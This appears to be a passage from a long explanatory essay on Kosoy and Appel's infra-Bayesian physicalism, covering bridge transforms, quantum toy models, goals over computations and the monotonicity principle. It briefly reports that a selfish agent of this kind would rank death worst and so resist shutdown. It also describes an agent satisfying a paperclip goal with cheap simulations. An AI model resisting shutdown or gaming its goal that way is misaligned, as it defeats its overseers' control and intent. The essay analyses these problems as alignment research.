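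If the rows are identical, the distance is 0, and the probability that the program isn't realised can be as high as 1. If they don't overlap, as when the lamp is always off for 0 and always on for 1, the distance is 1 and the universe certainly runs the program. The size of the physical difference doesn't matter. Suppose a needle replaces the lamp, pointing to 0 for one output and to one millionth of a degree for the other. The two distributions don't overlap, so the program runs. If the gap shrinks to zero, the program no longer has to run. Kosoy and Appel prove that the transform changes smoothly when all the sets are finite, but such jumps can occur when $\Phi$ is continuous.

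Mixing two hypotheses can also hide the fact that a program runs. Suppose the lamp is on exactly when the output is 1 under one hypothesis, and exactly when the output is 0 under another. The universe runs the program under both. But merging them with equal weights gives a single hypothesis under which the lamp is on half the time whatever the output is, so the rows are identical and the program need not run. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by applying the transform to each hypothesis separately and averaging the results. They would have to do this anyway, since hypotheses with different physical states can't be averaged directly.

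### Why ordinary probabilities are not enough

The lamp calculation relied on the agent's Knightian uncertainty about the output. An ordinary Bayesian agent would assign a single probability to each output, and the transform would then give a useless answer.

Suppose the agent gives output 0 a probability of 0.99 and output 1 a probability of 0.01, and the lamp has nothing to do with the program. The transform then allows at most a 1 per cent chance that the program isn't realised, even though nothing physical depends on it. This is because the function $s$ that changes every output to 1 moves all the probability assigned to "not realised" to output 1, and the hypothesis gives output 1 only 0.01 in total.

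Equal probabilities raise the limit to 50 per cent, but only if the contributions add up to just half of the total probability. Let $u$ be the probability that the program isn't realised, and let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the probabilities that it is realised with output 0 and with output 1. Changing every output to 0 gives $u + r_0 \le 0.5$, and changing every output to 1 gives $u + r_1 \le 0.5$. Adding these gives $2u + r_0 + r_1 \le 1$. If the three probabilities add up to 1, $u$ must be 0, so the program is certain to run.

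Under Knightian uncertainty, the hypothesis contains every distribution over the outputs, including one that gives output 1 a probability of 1. It therefore allows the result of changing all the outputs to 1.

It follows that an agent already certain of a program's output must think the universe runs that program. For example, if an agent knows what 2 plus 2 is, every computational universe it considers gives 4, and so does every member of $\alpha$. This raises the question of whether realisation is an objective fact or depends on what the agent knows.

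### Evidence that a program runs, but never that it doesn't

In the lamp example, 0.5 was only the highest probability that the program is not realised. The lowest is 0, even if the lamp has nothing to do with the program. If a set $\alpha$ passes the test in condition 2, any smaller set that still contains the true outputs passes too, because it leaves fewer replacements to check. The transform therefore always allows $\alpha$ to contain only the true computational universe, in which case the universe runs every program in $R$.

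Kosoy and Appel's reason for this is that a hypothesis may leave out detail. Kosoy pointed out to Filan that even a description in terms of quantum fields might be a coarse version of something finer, with further programs running at a level nobody knows about. Suppose, for example, that a hypothesis describes a room only by whether its lamp is on, and the lamp doesn't depend on a particular program. A more detailed description of the same room might include a memory chip that stores the program's output. If the coarse hypothesis had implied that the program wasn't running, the detailed one would contradict it, even though the two agree about the lamp.

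Under the transform, adding detail can therefore reveal more running programs, but never fewer. It may also reveal nothing new. For example, adding the position of every speck of dust in the room does not change the beliefs about programs if those positions are chosen at random in a way that depends only on the lamp.

The drawback is that no evidence can convince the agent that a program isn't running. Because the agent also plans for the worst case, it can't have the goal of preventing a program from running. A revised transform removed this restriction in 2025.

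### How the agent finds itself

An agent is itself a program, $G$, that takes a history $h$ of actions and observations and returns the next action, $G(h)$. The agent can therefore apply the test to itself and check whether a universe runs $G$, and on which histories. To do so, it has to know its own source code. An ordinary program can do this through quining, a standard technique for writing programs that can refer to their own text.

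In an example Kosoy gave Filan, the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It imagines $G$ responding to a red room by lifting its left hand, and then by lifting its right hand. If the physical world would look different in the two cases, the universe runs $G$ with a red room as input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one. An agent that has seen a red room rules out every hypothesis on which the universe doesn't run $G$ with that input.

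This agrees with the usual answer when there is one. Suppose the room is red with probability 0.6 and green with probability 0.4, and the agent lifts one hand. It has four possible policies, since it can lift either hand for each colour. Compare two policies that both lift the left hand in a green room but lift different hands in a red one. Under the first, the history is "red, left hand" with probability 0.6 and "green, left hand" with probability 0.4. Under the second, it is "red, right hand" with probability 0.6 and "green, left hand" with probability 0.4. The total variation distance between these distributions is 0.6, so the probability that $G$ doesn't run on "red" is at most 0.4, the probability of a green room. If the history turns out to be "red, left hand", $\alpha$ can contain both policies that lift the left hand in a red room, because nothing that happened depends on what the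 agent would have done in a green one. Kosoy and Appel prove a general version of this for agents that are separate from their environments.

This procedure replaces the observation bridge rule. A hypothesis contains only physics and its connections to programs, with no code for locating a camera. The agent supplies $G$, which is the same under every hypothesis, so its length doesn't favour one over another.

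The agent can more or less ignore the hypothesis that the universe doesn't run $G$, because nothing in such a universe depends on the agent's choice. The same applies to single observations. A hypothesis on which the universe runs $G$ only in green rooms has no bearing on what the agent should do in a red one. Kosoy told Filan that, strictly speaking, the agent never updates its beliefs. It chooses a complete policy in advance, and the part that applies in a given situation depends mainly on the hypotheses on which that situation occurs.

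Fake memories complicate this. Somebody could run $G$ on an invented history, so that the agent seems to remember a week in the factory that never happened. If the agent had to allow for every such case, it could never rely on its memory and so could never learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore let the agent count $G(h)$ as its own choice only if the universe also ran $G$ on every earlier stage of $h$, and $G$ really chose the actions that $h$ records. An agent that sleeps can still meet this condition, because its observations resume where they left off. Similarly, any computer the agent uses must have returned correct results so far. Kosoy and Appel call this part of the definition tentative because they have proved little about it.

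### Why AIXI can't simply learn this

AIXI can't learn this way of thinking from experience, because a program that looks for AIXI's source code would have to contain that code, which is infinitely long.

Kosoy gave Filan a toy example of how a computer could help. The example uses a halting oracle, an impossible device that reports whether any given program will ever finish. If the computer had one, AIXI would be a short program on that computer, and a hypothesis could refer to that program instead of an infinite text.

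A computable Cartesian agent could learn a hypothesis that includes its own source code, but a very intelligent one would need a lot of data to do so. Kosoy and Appel cite a result that an agent's intelligence, measured against Solomonoff's prior, can't exceed the length of the shortest program for it. A very intelligent agent must therefore have long source code, and any hypothesis that includes the code must also be long. If the code takes a million bits, the hypothesis has a prior weight of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$.

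Kosoy and Appel's theory has no perfect agent that corresponds to AIXI. They expect that for any margin, however small, there is a program that reads its own source code, searches through the possible policies and finds one whose loss is within that margin of the best. As of 2021, they hadn't proved this.

### Quantum mechanics as a test case

So far, a lamp in any state in $\Phi$ has been either on or off. Quantum mechanics instead describes a system by a wave function, which the Born rule turns into probabilities for the results of any one measurement. The rule doesn't give joint probabilities for quantities that can't be measured together, such as a particle's position and momentum. Physicists disagree about what the wave function represents. On the Copenhagen interpretation, it collapses to a single result when someone observes the system. On the many-worlds interpretation, it never collapses,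 and every result occurs in some branch of the universe.

In 2022 Kosoy told Filan about a way to fit this into the theory. A physical state in $\Phi$ lists a value for every measurable quantity. The probabilities for each quantity follow the Born rule, and the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about how the quantities are correlated. Because the agent plans for the worst case, and is always worse off when fewer programs run, its decisions depend on the correlations that make the universe run as few programs as possible. Kosoy compared this to a "really lazy" universe and expected it to contain one copy of everything. "There's no multiverse here", Kosoy said, except perhaps when an agent performs a strange quantum experiment on itself. By then Kosoy had sketched a proof but worked out only some simple cases in detail.

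A later post, *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, worked through the idea in a toy model and found that the expectation of a single copy was wrong. The agent in the model is a policy with a memory tape. It observes a quantum system, records the result and acts. The agent and the system together follow the usual quantum laws without collapse.

The smallest example has a single quantum bit, or qubit, which reads 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent reads it and then does either A or B. Someone outside could in principle measure the agent, its memory and the qubit as one system. For one such measurement, with three possible results, the probabilities depend on the agent's policy as follows:

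| Action after 0 | Action after 1 | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| B | A | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| B | B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent does A in both cases, so the measurement always gives result 1. If the universe doesn't run the agent on the reading 1, $\alpha$ must include a policy that does B after reading 1 (the second or fourth row). Condition 2 then lets us switch the agent to that policy. Result 1 has probability 1/4 under the second row's policy and 0 under the fourth's, so the probability that the universe doesn't run the agent on the reading 1 is at most 1/4. On the Copenhagen interpretation, the probability that the agent doesn't see a 1 is 1/2.

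The same argument applies to the reading 0, with the third row in place of the second. Each reading therefore goes unseen with probability at most 1/4, so the universe runs both copies of the agent, one that saw 0 and one that saw 1, with probability at least 1/2. Nobody could perform this measurement on a human being or a large computer. But in Kosoy's construction, the physical state includes a value for every possible measurement, whether or not anyone makes it, and some of these values depend on what the agent would have done after both readings.

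The post concludes that the theory amounts to "a form of many-worlds interpretation", but unlike the usual form, it gives probabilities for which branches occur. In a review of *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy accepts that copies of an agent can coexist in different branches and adds that only some branches occur. This view clearly differs from what Kosoy expected in 2022.

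It would count against the theory if it also changed the predictions that physicists have tested. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proves that an agent would notice no such change in the long run. If ordinary quantum mechanics makes an event very improbable, the highest probability that no copy of the agent sees it is close to 1. If the event is nearly certain, that probability is close to 0. For example, an agent that reads 1,000 qubits like the one above has a chance of about one in ten billion of recording fewer than 400 zeros. The theorem then makes it very nearly certain, in the worst case for which the agent plans, that no copy has such a record. The transform can never rule out that some copy sees an event, so the highest probability that one does is always 1. The post therefore has to state the result in terms of the probability that no copy sees it.

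The best policies also agree in the long run if the agent can always get from any situation to any other. When one early reading decides everything that follows, the expected losses can differ permanently, because the theory gives branches with lower losses more weight than the Copenhagen interpretation does.

The two interpretations can lead to different decisions in a thought experiment called Wigner's friend. The friend measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory. Suppose the friend takes the same action whatever the first measurement shows. If nothing has collapsed, Wigner is certain to get a particular result. But if the friend believes that the first measurement collapsed the particle, the friend will give that result only even odds. In the post's example, the friend wants to steer Wigner away from a bad result, and the best policy depends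 on whether the friend believes in collapse. Kosoy and Appel's theory selects the policy that is best if nothing collapses.

Kosoy calls the work a milestone in a review, because it wasn't obvious beforehand that the theory could handle quantum mechanics, but notes that someone still has to check the results for the revised transform. The toy model also avoids the hardest part of finding programs in a real universe. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* acknowledges that the division of the universe into agent and environment is specified manually, that $\Gamma$ contains only the agent's policy, and that the physics is assumed to depend on this policy. In a realistic version, $\Gamma$ would have to include programs that calculate the physics, such as one that checks whether the eleventh decimal place of some quantum probability is 7. The connection between the agent's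 code and the physical world would then have to follow from an account of how the agent came to exist. This account, called a "theory of origin" in the post, has not yet been formalized mathematically.

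## Goals stated as preferences over computations

If an agent can tell which programs a universe runs, the agent's designers can state its goal as a preference about programs. Wei Dai proposed this in 2009, twelve years before Kosoy and Appel, as part of what became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

### Preferences about how programs run

Dai reasons from the point of view of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm knows its own source code $S$, receives an input $X$ containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output $Y$. Every program that calls $S$ with the input $X$ then receives $Y$ and continues from there. The choice of $Y$ also determines what happens in programs that call another subroutine logically equivalent to $S$. If the AI cares how certain programs run, it can choose the output that makes them run the way it prefers.

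Dai treats the physical universe as one more program, with $S$ somewhere inside it. The agent doesn't know which program its universe is, so its designers give it a list of candidates and a utility function over the ways the whole list might run. If $E_i$ is the complete record of how the $i$-th program runs, the agent returns

$$Y^{*} = \arg\max_{Y} \sum_{E_1, E_2, \dots} P_Y(E_1, E_2, \dots)\, U(E_1, E_2, \dots)$$

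where $P_Y$ is its estimate of how the programs run if $S$ returns $Y$. Dai leaves this estimate to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine, which nobody knew how to write.

A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging shows how such preferences affect a decision. An agent has $100, and a reliable predictor named Omega tosses a coin. After heads, Omega asks for the $100. After tails, Omega pays $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Dai writes this as a short program that calls $S$, and considers one run for each side of the coin. An agent that pays when asked ends with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. One that refuses ends with $100 either way. The UDT agent therefore pays, even though it can see that the coin landed heads, because it cares about both runs. If Omega is right with probability $q$ whichever way the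 agent decides, paying is better when $q$ is above 0.505.

For a goal like making paperclips, preferences about the physical universe have to be translated into preferences about the program it corresponds to. Dai lists doing this faithfully as a major open problem. An engineer would have to find the paperclips in the record of each program's run. Soares assigns this task to a function $N$ but doesn't define it.

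Kosoy and Appel reverse this arrangement. In their approach, designers choose a program they understand, and each hypothesis about physics determines whether the universe runs it. Dai also allows that people may care directly about mathematical structures that exist nowhere physically, whereas in Kosoy and Appel's examples a computation counts only if the universe runs it.

### Whether UDT removes the need for bridge rules

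Some readers of Bensinger's essays on bridge hypotheses replied that UDT doesn't have the problem. A UDT agent searches a program for places that call its own code, so it doesn't seem to need a separate rule to map tiles to colours. One critic conceded that UDT might be part of the answer. But as UDT is usually written, the agent looks for the best map from sequences of sensory input to actions, so someone has already decided what counts as input. UDT also leaves open which prior over universes to use, and how to recognise a physical process that performs the agent's computation in another format.

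A defender answered that a preprocessor could encode whatever the sensors deliver and pass it on to UDT. The defender thought that reducing a problem to ones researchers would have to solve anyway counts as solving it. The critic then asked what happens when the agent gets a new sensor. An agent with bridge hypotheses can decide to treat any event in its memory as an observation and learn what it means, but it is unclear how UDT's map would change. Bensinger added that merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier or if researchers learn something about the original ones from it.

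The critic seems right that UDT left most of the work undone. The bridge transform supplies one of the missing parts. It defines when a physical state reveals the output of a computation, and this definition does not depend on the state's format.

### A selfish agent and a sealed warehouse

In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a loss function $L(y, \alpha)$ depends on the outputs of all programs, $y$, and on the set $\alpha$ of computational universes that the physical state leaves open. If every member of $\alpha$ gives a program the same output, the universe runs that program. The simplest goal is to have some program $r$ run:

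$$L(y,\alpha) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y'(r) = y(r) \text{ for every } y' \in \alpha \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The physical state doesn't appear in the formula. One reader asked why a hypothesis needs physical states if the loss doesn't depend on them. Kosoy answered that they matter for the prior, since a simple theory of physics should get a high probability, but thought it might be possible to reformulate the theory without them.

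For a selfish agent, the relevant program is its own source code. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy gives the example of an agent that wants the universe to run its code on an input describing a nice bath and tasty food. An agent that cares about others can value programs representing other people, or a single program representing a whole society and the interactions within it.

The selfish version starts from an ordinary loss $L(d)$, which scores a complete life $d$ of actions and observations. Let $X_{y\alpha}$ be the set of histories the agent really lives through, each including the action it takes at the end. The loss is then

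$$L_{\text{phys}}(y,\alpha) = \min_{ha \,\in\, X_{y\alpha}} \;\; \max_{d \text{ begins with } ha} L(d)$$

The minimum selects the copy of the agent that does best. If the universe stops running that copy early, the maximum fills in the rest of its life with the worst possible events.

Suppose a full life lasts three days and the loss is the number of days without a bath. One copy of the agent bathes on the first day, and then the universe stops running it. The two missing days count as days without a bath, so its loss is 2. Another copy lives all three days and bathes on the last two, so its loss is 1. The agent's loss is the smaller of the two, 1, so the first copy doesn't affect it. If the universe contains a single copy that lives a full life, the formula gives the ordinary loss of that life. Kosoy and Appel prove that the formula's expected loss also matches the ordinary expected loss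 when the agent is separate from its environment and the environment doesn't run extra simulations of it.

The same method lets the loss depend on things the agent never sees, such as the contents of the sealed warehouse. The designers write a program $T$ that computes the next state of the warehouse from its present state, the agent's action and whatever nature does. They write a loss function over histories that include these states. A history counts only if the universe runs the agent's code on the observations in it and runs $T$ on the states.

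### A loss function for gliders

Kosoy and Appel work out the case of an agent that wants gliders in the Game of Life. Their definition covers any cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that change by a fixed local rule. Let $N_t$ be the set of cells needed to compute one cell's state $t$ steps later. In Life, $N_t$ is a square $2t+1$ cells wide. Let $T_t$ be the program that computes the later state from the cells in $N_t$.

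The universe may compute only part of a grid's history. Kosoy and Appel describe such a part by a finite set $C$ of cells at particular times, together with a function $h$ that gives the state of each. The pair $(C, h)$ is admissible if it meets two conditions whenever $C$ contains a cell $c$ at time $t_2$ and $t_1$ is an earlier time:

$$\text{(1)} \quad (t_1,\, c+v) \in C \quad \text{for every } v \in N_{t_2-t_1}$$

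$$\text{(2)} \quad T^{y}_{t_2-t_1}\big(v \mapsto h(t_1, c+v)\big) = h(t_2, c) \quad \text{for every } y \in \alpha$$

Condition 1 requires $C$ to contain everything in the past that could have influenced the cell. In condition 2, $T^{y}$ is the output that the computational universe $y$ assigns to the program. All members of $\alpha$ have to agree on that output, so the universe must really run the calculation, and the result must match $h$. If $Z_\alpha$ is the set of admissible pairs, and $L(g)$ scores a complete history $g$ of the infinite grid, the loss is

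$$L_{\text{c-phys}}(y,\alpha) = \min_{(C,h)\, \in\, Z_\alpha} \;\; \max_{g \text{ agrees with } h \text{ on } C} L(g)$$

For example, let the loss be 0 if there is a glider somewhere on the grid at step 4, and 1 otherwise. To show a glider at that step, $C$ must contain its three-by-three frame. It must also contain a square five cells wide at step 3, and squares of seven, nine and eleven cells at steps 2, 1 and 0. That makes

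$$9 + 25 + 49 + 81 + 121 = 285$$

cell states. If the universe runs the calculations that link them, the loss is 0, whether it does so on a laptop or in some process that nobody would recognise as a computer. If the calculations stop at step 3, the loss is 1. The rules of Life may guarantee a glider at the next step, but the formula allows the cells outside $C$ to take any values, including ones that break the rules.

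The definition works less well for an agent that wants as many gliders as possible. The program $T_t$ depends on the states around a cell but not on where the cell is. So once the universe has computed one glider, a history with a thousand copies of the same patch, spaced far apart, also meets both conditions. The minimum then selects that history, or one with a million copies. Under the formula as written, the agent could simulate a single glider and stop. Designers could probably avoid this by choosing a program that takes the whole starting grid as its input, because a grid with a thousand gliders is then a different input from a grid with one.

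### Diamonds, paperclips and people

Designers writing a loss function for diamonds first choose a theory of physics in which they can define "diamond". They could use a classical theory and define diamond by its hardness and chemical behaviour, or use quantum mechanics and define it by its molecular structure. The two definitions may agree in our universe and differ in others. Kosoy and Appel compare this to Twin Earth, a thought experiment about a planet with a liquid that behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. They think neither definition is the right one and that designers can choose between them.

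The theory then takes the place of the rules of Life. A history that contains diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates the theory from the corresponding starting state. The theory will usually be incomplete, and the designers can represent its gaps with Knightian uncertainty. Kosoy and Appel list theories that involve chance as an open problem.

A paperclip maximiser works in the same way. Suppose a program calculates how far a piece of steel wire springs back after a machine bends it, and outputs 2 degrees. If the agent is right that the wire in the factory would have sprung back 3 degrees had the program output 3, then the answer can be read from the wire, and the universe runs the program. The agent may describe the wire in terms of quantum fields or something nobody has discovered yet. It needs to know how the field values depend on the program's output,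 but doesn't need a list of which fields are paperclips.

Kosoy and Appel think human preferences are not very different from a preference for diamonds. Most of what people value involves other people and their relationships. One could imagine a loss function based on a "theory of people" implicit in the human brain, though nobody has written down such a theory.

Kosoy and Appel expect goals of this kind to be easier to transfer from a person to an AI because such goals don't refer to anyone's senses or limbs. Kosoy also told Filan that facts about which programs run, and what they output, could give a person and an AI a common subject on which the AI can be truthful. This would help researchers who hope to train "reporters" that answer people's questions honestly, because an AI's model of the world may have little in common with a person's.

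### A simulated paperclip is worth as much as a metal one

If the agent values a computation, it can't matter whether steel wire or a computer carries it out. Filan tested this with two worlds, a quantum one containing a computer that simulates a classical universe, and a classical one containing a computer that simulates a quantum universe. Filan suggested that the loss function doesn't distinguish the two worlds, and Kosoy agreed that this was "about right". Both worlds run the quantum and classical computations, and nothing in $y$ or $\alpha$ records which one runs on the other.

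Filan also asked about preferences that depend on physics, such as wanting chairs if the world is classical and sofas if it is quantum. Kosoy answered that, in a sense, the agent can't have such preferences.

Kosoy sees an advantage in stating goals over computations, because an agent with such a goal can keep it whatever it discovers the world is made of. People might discover that everything consists of strings, or that our world is a simulation, and Kosoy doubts that this should change how much they like trees or happy people. De Blanc's agent had to decide what its old goal meant in the terms of a new theory, and valuing computations would have spared it that problem. The view also seems attractive when applied to people, since someone who thinks a mind is a kind of computation has little reason to care less about a person because of what that person's brain is made of.

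Stating a goal as a preference over computations is much less attractive for most objects. People buy paperclips to hold paper together, and a simulated paperclip can hold only simulated paper. If the agent can simulate a million paperclips for less than it costs to make a thousand out of steel, it will build a computer and make no steel paperclips. The factory owner would regard this as the same kind of failure as the agent taping a photograph over its camera, even though the agent has exactly what it values.

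Designers might be able to make such substitutes require much more computation. They could define the loss function over a program that simulates the whole Earth, including the offices that order the paperclips, and count only paperclips that reach those offices. A computer that simulated one warehouse would then not count. Kosoy and Appel mention a related possibility, a loss function that counts only the copies of an agent in "baseline reality". But a computer large enough to simulate the whole Earth would still count as much as the Earth itself, because the loss function cannot encode the fact that only one of them is real.

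Whether this counts against the theory depends on whether such a preference makes sense. Kosoy thinks that giving up the distinction between real and simulated things also removes the hard question of what makes something real. But the factory owner can know that the paper is still loose without answering that question, and many ordinary goals seem closer to the owner's than to caring about a simulated person.

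### More programs can never be worse

In the 2021 version of the theory, an agent can't want a program not to run. Kosoy and Appel call this restriction the monotonicity principle. It states that a universe that runs more computations can never have a higher loss, as long as the outputs of the computations stay the same. In symbols,

$$L(y,\alpha') \le L(y,\alpha) \quad \text{whenever } y \in \alpha' \subseteq \alpha$$

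because a smaller set means that the physical state settles more facts about programs.

The principle holds because the bridge transform can show that a program runs but never that it doesn't. Suppose the designers ignore the principle and give the agent a loss of 10 if a certain program runs and 0 if it doesn't. The agent can cut the program's power supply, which adds 1 to the loss. If it leaves the program running, the loss is 10. If it cuts the power, the transform still can't rule out that the program runs somewhere unnoticed. The agent plans for the worst case, so it expects a loss of 11 from cutting the power and leaves the program running.

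More generally, the agent behaves as if its designers had given it the loss

$$L_{\max}(y,\alpha) = \max_{y \,\in\, \alpha' \,\subseteq\, \alpha} L(y,\alpha')$$

which always obeys the principle. Kosoy and Appel prove that $L$ and $L_{\max}$ have the same worst-case expected value under any belief the transform can produce. Designers may therefore write any loss function they like, but the agent will ignore the parts that break the principle.

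Kosoy has illustrated this with a selfish agent that has no memory and only two possible experiences, a red room and a green room. Let $L_{\varnothing}$, $L_R$, $L_G$ and $L_{RG}$ be its losses when the universe runs it on neither room, on the red room only, on the green room only, and on both. The principle requires

$$L_{\varnothing} \ge L_R, \quad L_{\varnothing} \ge L_G, \quad L_R \ge L_{RG}, \quad L_G \ge L_{RG}$$

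so seeing neither room is the worst case and seeing both is the best. The agent may strongly prefer green to red, but it can't regard a red room as worse than no experience at all.

Now suppose the red room is a torture chamber and the designers choose the losses in the second column below. The agent acts on those in the third:

| What the universe runs | Intended loss | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
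| Neither room | 5 | 10 |
| Red room only | 10 | 10 |
| Green room only | 0 | 7 |
| Both rooms | 7 | 7 |

The designers wanted the agent to rank torture below nothing, but the agent is indifferent between the two. It is also indifferent to creating a second copy of itself in the torture chamber, as long as the first copy is in the green room.

For a selfish agent, death is always the worst outcome, which Kosoy and Appel note is a reason to expect trouble when people try to shut it down. Any agent of this kind ranks nothing below the destruction of everything it cares about, and it never considers the addition of a separate world to be a change for the worse, however much that world's inhabitants suffer. Filan gives the example of two programs, one a happy person's life and the other the life of someone who wishes not to exist. The agent can like the first much more than the second, but it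 can be no worse than indifferent to the second.

### Four responses to the clash with human preferences

Most people can describe a life or a world that would be worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel call the clash odd and offer four responses, roughly in order of how plausible they found them in 2021.

Their favourite is that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but human beings aren't perfect physicalists. People evolved without needing to regard themselves as part of physics, and took centuries to stop treating their minds as special. Describing human preferences might require a theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe, with an extra rule that predicts which of several copies "I" will turn out to be. This may explain why people have such preferences, but it doesn't show that they are mistaken. An AI that helps people would have to act on these preferences either way.

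The next response is that the mathematics is flawed. Kosoy and Appel knew of an easy fix, which was to keep only the possibilities in which as few programs as possible run. They rejected it because more detailed hypotheses would then contradict less detailed ones, and they expected this to make learning harder.

They also suggest that an agent can never be sure what follows its death, because it has never died before. Suppose that death with nothing afterwards has a loss of 10, that a life of torture has a loss of 7, and that the agent gives a 60 per cent chance to an afterlife with a loss of 0. Its expected loss from dying is then $0.4 \times 10 = 4$, so it prefers death to torture and still obeys the principle. This matches the human choice, but the reason is strange, because people can prefer death to torture without believing in an afterlife. This agent would choose torture if it stopped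 believing in one.

The last response is to accept the principle and its consequences. When a reader asked how the theory could describe people, who easily imagine outcomes worse than the end of the universe, Kosoy replied that the short answer was "I don't know". About a year after the original article, Kosoy still considered this the strongest objection to the theory and thought every known solution required accepting something philosophically strange.

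Kosoy and Appel argue that the practical damage might be limited. An AI that learned a person's loss function and applied it under the principle would usually do close to what the person wanted. It could choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something worse, but it would face that choice only after a great deal had already gone wrong. It could also fail if it had to satisfy several people. For example, it might build one world for Alice and a separate one for Bob, and consider this an excellent compromise even if Alice's world contained things that Bob regards as atrocities. Under the principle, Bob's loss function can't count those atrocities against the plan. Kosoy and Appel admit that they may have overlooked other failures.

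### A transform that can rule programs out

In April 2025, Marcus Ogren and Kosoy published a revised transform that removes the restriction. They call it the conservative bridge transform and the original the liberal bridge transform. The conservative transform starts from the easy workaround that Kosoy and Appel had rejected.

It takes the output of the liberal transform and keeps only the maximal members, written $\Omega_{\max}$. In these, the sets $\alpha$ are as large as the hypothesis permits, so the universe runs no more programs than it has to. Some possibilities then have to go back in, because the agent must allow that any member of $\alpha$ gives the true outputs. Ogren and Kosoy add them with the same swaps $s$ and deletions $\chi$ that define the liberal transform:

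$$\Omega = \big\{\, \chi\,(s \times \mathrm{id})_{*}\,\omega \;:\; \omega \in \Omega_{\max},\; s: \Gamma \to \Gamma \,\big\}$$

The conservative transform consists of everything in $\Omega$, all mixtures and limits of these, and every contribution obtained by lowering some of their probabilities.

In the earlier example of a lamp that depends on a program half the time, the liberal transform allowed any probability from 0 to 0.5 that the program doesn't run. The conservative transform allows any probability from 0 to 0.5 that it does run. If nothing in the hypothesis, including the lamp, depends on the program, that maximum is 0. The agent that can cut the power now expects a loss of 1 if it does so and 10 if it doesn't, so it cuts the power.

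Designers can now write loss functions for programs they want to prevent. A selfish agent with several copies no longer has to care only about the copy that does best. It could, for example, try to improve the life of the one that does worst. Ogren and Kosoy also consider whether an AI might harm people by simulating them in enough detail to make them suffer. An agent with a loss function against such simulations can still predict that an operation without anaesthetic would hurt. It can use rough rules that narrow down the patient's response without determining it exactly, because the universe then doesn't run the full computation. Ogren and Kosoy warn that too much caution could stop the agent from learning, and suggest that the agent might have to ignore what happens on one trusted computer.

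The new transform keeps several useful properties of the old one. Applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. Its output still satisfies the rule that an agent can't be sure of a program's result unless the universe runs that program. The transform can produce every belief about programs that satisfies this rule, including beliefs under which certain programs don't run.

It loses a property that had seemed natural. Under the liberal transform, an agent that rules out some possibilities about physics and program outputs never has to consider new possibilities about which programs run. Ogren and Kosoy give a counterexample with a single physical state and two computational universes, $\Gamma = \{1, 2\}$, which can be thought of as the two possible outputs of one program.

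An agent that knows nothing allows for both outputs. The largest possible $\alpha$ is $\{1,2\}$, so the conservative transform implies that the program certainly doesn't run. If the agent learns that the output is 1, the only possible $\alpha$ is $\{1\}$, so the program certainly runs. If the agent's loss is 10 when the program runs, its expected loss rises from 0 to 10 because it learned a fact about arithmetic, although nothing physical has changed. Under the liberal transform, the worst case is 10 both before and after, because the ignorant agent had already allowed for the program running.

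More detailed physics can cause the same kind of reversal, for instance when a fuller description of a room adds the memory chip that stores a program's output. With the old transform, an agent could never rule out that a simulated person was suffering somewhere in the room. With the new one, it can be certain that nobody is, simply because its description of the room leaves out the chip. It is unclear whether such reversals make learning harder, since Ogren and Kosoy still list a theory of learning for these agents as the biggest gap in the work.

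## Whether valuing computations brings the same difficulties back

A goal about computations still needs a definition of a paperclip. The engineers at the factory have to write a program $T$ that simulates wire, and a loss function that picks out the paperclips in what $T$ computes. A mistake in either would be as hard to notice as a mistake in a value bridge rule, because no observation can show whether the goal matches what the engineers meant to value.

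### One definition instead of many

The definition is part of the goal, so its length doesn't affect the agent's beliefs, and an agent that wants diamonds can agree about physics with one that wants paperclips. A universal recogniser would also have this advantage, but it would have to find paperclips in any theory. Defining $T$ takes less work, because it only has to simulate wire, and a single bridge transform does the matching for every goal and every theory.

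But the transform can only match what a hypothesis connects. Let $F$ be a program that computes how quantum fields change. For the agent to conclude that the fields in the factory also run $T$, it has to believe something like

$$T(c(x)) = c(F(x))$$

where $c$ turns a state of the fields, $x$, into a state of the wire. The map $c$ is a value bridge rule in all but name. It has moved from the agent's beliefs about physics to its beliefs about mathematics, where it is easier to check: the agent can run both programs and compare the results, whereas nothing could test the old map $\nu$.

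A mathematician who spent three months studying the theory with Kosoy doubted that this makes hypotheses short. Each one must include the physical laws as well as beliefs about what programs output and how those outputs relate to physics. Kosoy answers that any agent needs beliefs about calculations it hasn't done yet, so the comparison with AIXI is unfair. That seems right about the outputs, but it doesn't settle how much the beliefs relating them to physics lengthen a hypothesis.

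The connections also raise a difficulty that Kosoy and Appel don't discuss, though it seems to follow from their definitions. Take two hypotheses that both predict a wire will spring back 2 degrees. The first connects the wire to $T$, so the angle would have been different if $T$'s output had been different. The second calculates the angle with its own code and never refers to $T$, so the angle would have been the same. No measurement can distinguish the two, so their relative odds stay where the prior put them, as they did for the maps that counted wires and ink drawings. Under the second hypothesis, nothing establishes that the universe runs $T$, so an agent that plans for the worst case gives a tray of steel paperclips no value.

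The agent can ignore any hypothesis that doesn't connect physics to its own program $G$, because nothing in that hypothesis's universe depends on what the agent does. It has no similar reason to ignore a hypothesis that doesn't connect physics to $T$. Kosoy has sketched a prior in which each hypothesis is a machine that can make queries about two computational universes, and may treat them as physically distinguishable only if it has made a query whose answer differs between them. The sketch doesn't explain why a machine would make a query about $T$ when it could do the calculation itself.

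Kosoy and Appel point out another difficulty. An intelligent physicalist agent gives a low prior probability to a world that is divided into agent and environment, because describing such a world in physicalist terms requires the agent's whole source code. AIXI has the opposite problem with physicalism. They suggest measuring description length relative to the agent's own code, which might make the two views about equally simple for a selfish agent.

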